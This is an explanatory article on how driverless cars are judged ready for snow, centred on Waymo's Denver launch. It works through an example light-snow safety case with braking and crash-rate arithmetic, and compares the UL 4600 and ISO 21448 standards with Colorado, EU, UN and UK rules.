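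Mixed reality would make such tests much safer. A real car could drive on a snowy track, with real grip and real snowflakes in front of its sensors, while avoiding a virtual truck. In the small-car experiment, the software for depth images kept whichever object was closer at each point, real or virtual, so a snowflake in front of a virtual truck would correctly hide part of it. But the camera software drew virtual objects over the real image, so the truck would cover the flakes and be too easy to see. Testers would have to fix this before using the method in a blizzard.

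Track tests cover only the hazards that someone thought to include, on whatever snow is there that day. Incidents on public roads can show how much the simulator leaves out. If 3 of a fleet's next 10 serious incidents involved something the simulator couldn't produce, it would be missing about 30% of the risk, although with so few incidents the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. A company that checks minor incidents this way, such as a car stopping for no reason in falling snow, could discover a missing hazard before it injures anyone.

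## Deciding that a car is ready for snow: Waymo in Denver

Simulation, track tests and winter driving each leave gaps, and a company has to decide when it has enough evidence to carry passengers. Waymo brought test cars to Denver in September 2025 and opened driverless rides to the public there on 1 September 2026. According to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, the city averages about 56 inches of snow a year, or 47 by the 30-year normal at its airport. Nashville, the coldest city Waymo had served until then, gets less than five inches.

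Waymo could decide to launch in Denver without deciding to drive in snow, since it could serve the city on dry days and park its cars in every storm. TNW reports that the company did not say whether the cars would drive in snow. Waymo has said that its cars come to a safe stop when conditions deteriorate.

### The winter programme

The Denver Gazette (2025) reported that when Waymo arrived in Denver in September 2025, it had not yet validated its cars for driverless operation in snow. The following month, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* described how the company planned to do so.

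The first step was to sort winter conditions into types. Falling snow ranges from a light dusting to a whiteout, and the road may be icy, slushy, well ploughed or marked only by tyre tracks. These conditions cause different failures. A whiteout over a gritted road mainly affects the sensors. On a clear night after a thaw, the sensors may work perfectly while the tyres have almost no grip.

In Denver, Waymo uses its Ojai electric van, which has lidar, radar and 13 cameras, with heating and automatic cleaning to keep them clear. The heating and cleaning should help with iced-over lenses, which made detection worse in the tests described earlier, but they can't remove the flakes between the car and a pedestrian. To deal with falling snow, Waymo says it has improved how its radar tracks objects and redesigned its lidar to see through bad weather. Morteza Lahijanian, who develops algorithms for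 autonomous systems at the University of Colorado Boulder, told The Denver Gazette that snow can cover road signs and that hail could damage the sensors on the roof.

Waymo also says its software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road, and that the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less traction. Waymo gives no figures for how often the software is right. Frances Zhu of the Colorado School of Mines told Westword that black ice is "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors" (*Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?*).

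Waymo describes each car as a mobile weather station that shares information with the rest of its fleet in the city, so data from a car that slips could help the next one. The data is more useful when cars pass often. Suppose 50 cars average 15 mph in an area with 1,200 miles of streets. Together they cover 750 miles an hour, so one passes down a typical street about every 1.6 hours, and down a quiet one much less often. After sunset, a wet street can freeze in less time than that.

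Waymo uses closed tracks and simulation to test its cars in conditions that are too dangerous or too rare to look for on public roads. On the tracks, its engineers make the car lose traction on ice. In simulation, they have driven it down a snowy Bourbon Street in New Orleans, shortly after the city had what Waymo calls a once-in-100-year snowfall.

By October 2025, Waymo had also driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. In March 2026, it released videos of its cars driving in snow in Denver and five other cities. The videos show that the cars can handle some snowy streets, but not how often they fail, because the company chooses which drives to publish. Waymo's account of the programme leaves out the numbers that would be more useful: how often a specialist had to take over per snowy mile, how far away the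 car detects pedestrians in falling snow, and how often it mistakes ice for wet road.

### A test winter with little snow

Waymo's cars were supposed to gain some of the missing experience with snow in Denver, but they encountered hardly any. About a dozen cars spent the winter mapping the city with employees in the driver's seat. Colorado had its warmest winter in 131 years of records and its lowest snowpack, according to the Colorado Climate Center's *Water Year 2026 In Review*.

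Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp told Westword that this didn't matter much, because what one car learns benefits the whole fleet, including lessons from "routine snowstorms in Minneapolis". The argument is reasonable for sensors, since a snowflake scatters a laser pulse the same way in both cities, but it is weaker for anything that depends on local roads, such as which streets the city ploughs, where the ploughs leave the snow, and how often slush melts in the afternoon sun and refreezes overnight. Karp said Waymo was still working out some local details, including where to pick people up when snowbanks line the kerb.

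Waymo launched despite the mild winter, though later than its original target of early 2026. In March, Hoodline's *Snow or no, Waymo robotaxis set to invade Denver streets* (2026) reported that state regulators and local leaders would not approve full commercial service until they saw how the cars handled ice and snow. Either they were satisfied after seeing the cars in very little snow, or they could not insist on more. Colorado law makes the second explanation more likely.

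Waymo expanded in stages. Employees rode in the cars for more than a month before the public could (Chuang, 2026, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*). The public service then began with selected riders and "dozens" of cars in a 60-square-mile area (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). Both stages took place in summer, so they tested the cars on Denver's streets and in its traffic, but not in winter conditions.

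### The first snow after launch

The snow also arrived late the following season. Denver usually gets its first measurable snow around 19 October, but it still hadn't had any by 2 December 2026 (Lockley, *Two West Waves Bring Heavy Snow to the Mountains*, 2026). On 6 December, a storm covered roads in metro Denver with snow and left 8 to 12 inches in parts of Colorado (星島日報, *科羅拉多州冬季風暴 部分地區積雪8至12吋*, 2026). It also closed the eastbound lanes of Interstate 70 on the plains to the east (Focal News, *Denver International Airport Recovers After Morning Ground Stop*, 2026).

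It is unclear whether Waymo's driverless cars carried passengers through that storm. A pause would have fit the company's recent practice, since two weeks earlier it had stopped rides in the San Francisco Bay Area ahead of forecast storms, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). If the cars kept running, the useful data would be how many miles they drove on snow and how often they slipped, stopped or requested help.

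No robotaxi company appears to offer driverless rides in heavy snow or over mountain roads. In November, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) still described Detroit's winter as a test that Waymo and Tesla had yet to face. Waymo's Denver service covers only the city and its immediate edge. The main route to the ski resorts is Interstate 70, and Waymo has taken its driverless cars off freeways nationwide, as KOA's *Waymo Pulls Vehicles From All U.S. Freeways* (2026) reported. The blizzard on an 8% descent is therefore well outside Waymo's current service.

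### A safety case for light snow

Engineers can set out a decision like this as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case requires a company to state exactly what it claims and why it believes it, so that others can look for weak points.

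The claim that a driverless car is safe enough in light snow on city streets first needs a definition of "light snow". In this invented example, it means the car can see at least 200 metres, no more than 2 centimetres of snow lies on the road, and the car drives at up to 40 km/h on nearly flat streets. The claim then depends on the five narrower claims in the table.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
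|---|---|---|
| The car recognises when snow is no longer light | Its readings compared with those of weather stations and human observers | Black ice may look like wet road |
| It detects people and vehicles in time | Labelled recordings from snowy drives | People may have missed the same hidden pedestrians when labelling |
| It can stop within the distance it can see | Braking tests on a snowy track | Snow in the city may be more slippery |
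| It reaches a safe place when the weather worsens | Simulated storms and practice recalls of the fleet | Snowbanks may block the kerb, and every car may need to stop at once |
| It crashes no more often than human drivers | Miles driven in light snow | Too few miles |

Doubt about the first claim can also undermine the third. Suppose the car detects pedestrians at 50 metres and reacts in half a second. At 40 km/h, it needs 37 metres to stop on flat packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, so the third claim holds. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, it needs about 69 metres. The third claim is therefore true only if the car also recognises ice, which is the weakest part of the first claim.

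The company could improve its ice detection or lower the car's speed. A slower car is less useful and may annoy other drivers, but at 33 km/h it stops within 50 metres even on that ice. This part of the safety case then no longer depends on the uncertain assumption that the car will recognise the ice.

The last claim is the hardest to support. Human drivers in Waymo's cities are involved in about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A car that was only as safe as those drivers would have an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Waymo would need about 800,000 miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its car is safer. If human drivers have injury crashes three times as often in light snow, about 265,000 miles in those conditions would be enough.

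If a Denver fleet drove 5,000 miles on each snowy day and the city had 30 such days a winter, the fleet would need nearly two winters to cover 265,000 miles and more than five to cover 800,000. Test miles with a specialist at the wheel are also weaker evidence, because the specialist may have prevented a crash. Engineers can replay each takeover in simulation to estimate what the car would have done, but the result depends on how well the simulator models snow.

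All five claims have to be true for the case to hold. If a company is 95% sure of each, its confidence in the whole case could be as low as 75%. Launching in snow would then need stronger evidence or tighter limits, such as operating only in daytime and on ploughed streets.

### Standards for making the case

Two standards guide this kind of argument. Koopman led the work on UL 4600, which was first published in 2020 and covers the safety case itself. It lists many hazards and questions, and a company must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. Someone independent must assess the answers. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or require any particular sensor.

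UL 4600 also requires the company to keep checking its safety case after launch, using measurements that would reveal a false assumption. For light snow, the company might measure how often wheels slip on streets the software has labelled as only wet. If engineers expected one such slip per 10,000 snowy miles and the fleet recorded five, the company would have reason to tighten its limits before anyone was hurt.

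ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part is working as intended. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken brake sensor. A lidar that correctly records a cloud of snowflakes is not faulty, but the car may still brake for the cloud or miss a person behind it. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour and classify situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the car drives, and test the car to find unknown ones.

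A Denver winter with plenty of snow would have been useful mainly for finding unknown hazards. Known ones, such as packed snow, can be tested on a track. Driving through a real storm might reveal, for example, that the cars misidentify the ridge left by a snowplough as a kerb and fail to pull over.

Waymo's published criteria for approving new software include predicted crash risk, compliance with traffic law, cybersecurity and how well the car avoids collisions that others cause. To measure collision avoidance, Waymo has compared its software with a model of a human driver who is always alert. In reconstructions of fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, the model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Chandler gets almost no snow, so to use the same test for Denver, Waymo would have to decide how fast the modeled driver would go on packed snow and how soon that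 driver would see a pedestrian through falling snow.

The published criteria also leave out the scores that software must reach, so outsiders can see what kinds of evidence Waymo considers but not how much would be enough to approve driving in snow.

### When a company judges its own case

The company that writes a safety case chooses the claims, collects the evidence and decides when the remaining doubt is small enough. Because it wants to launch, it may give too little weight to evidence that it is wrong, even if it is acting honestly.

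In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe. Waymo's good record in warm cities could encourage a similar assumption that its cars are safe in snow.

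Defenders of safety cases reply that outside auditors can check a company's work. Outside auditors, including the German testing company TÜV SÜD, have reviewed parts of Waymo's safety programme. An auditor can ask to see failed tests as well as successful ones, and check whether the company followed its own rules as a launch date approached.

An audit helps only if the auditor examines the right thing. Checking that Waymo has a sound process for approving software doesn't show whether its cars can detect a child behind a snowbank. The Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which failed to catch the errors. Under UL 4600, the independent assessor doesn't have to come from another company.

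Publishing more of Waymo's case that its cars are ready for snow would help, because researchers with no stake in the launch could then challenge it. Waymo might reasonably keep its software and some test scenarios private, but it could still publish the weather limits it uses in Denver and the evidence for each one. People could then compare those limits with what the cars do in the next storm.

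### What the law requires

Colorado leaves the decision that a car is ready for snow almost entirely to the company. A 2017 state law requires only that self-driving cars comply with state and federal driving laws and bars cities and counties from adding their own rules, according to Axios' *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026* (2025). Denver's transport department told CBS News that it has no regulatory role in how the cars operate. Waymo did not have to prove to the city that its cars could drive in snow, or tell the city when they would stop driving.

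Ordinary traffic law still applies, including the rule against driving too fast for conditions such as ice. However, a spokesperson for the Colorado State Patrol told Chuang that officers can pull over a driverless car but can't issue a citation, because state law doesn't count the operating company as a driver. California's DMV, by contrast, could bar Waymo's cars from every freeway in the state.

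In the European Union, a company must get its car's operational design domain approved, including any weather limits. According to TNW, Regulation 2022/1426 requires the car to perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre" at the edge of that domain and reach a minimal risk condition. Approval also involves tests and audits covering normal traffic, critical situations and system failures. A company that wants to include snow must therefore provide evidence about dangerous events in snow before launch.

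The regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible target, about a third of the average American rate of one per 3.2 million hours. By RAND's method, demonstrating this would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, which no company could complete in snow before launch. The approval therefore has to rest mostly on scenarios and the argument that connects them, and the scenarios could still leave out a situation that nobody thought of.

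UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries in Europe and elsewhere apply, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. The manufacturer must show how the system detects conditions that shorten its sensors' range and how it responds, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation that would also cover driverless cars and require a safety case.

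Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle for particular locations and circumstances, which can include the weather. The Act's safety principles must aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That is a higher standard than average human driving, and it is sensible for snow because a careful driver might decide not to set out. The government has been aiming to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027. Much will depend on what evidence is required under the detailed rules.

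| Law | Weather limits | Evidence on rare conditions before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | The company sets its own | None required |
| European Union | Part of the approved domain, with a required safe response at its edge | Required, including critical situations |
| UN Regulation 157 | The system must detect and respond to reduced sensor range | Required for foreseeable situations within its domain |
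| Britain | The authorisation can specify them | Required in principle, with details still to come |

Waymo will soon have to meet the European requirements. It planned to start mapping Munich in autumn 2026 for a service in late 2027. European approval takes longer than Colorado's approach and limits small series of fully automated vehicles to 1,500 a year, according to TNW. In Denver, Waymo can decide privately how much snow its cars can handle, but to carry passengers through a Bavarian winter, it will have to tell a regulator what that limit is and justify it.
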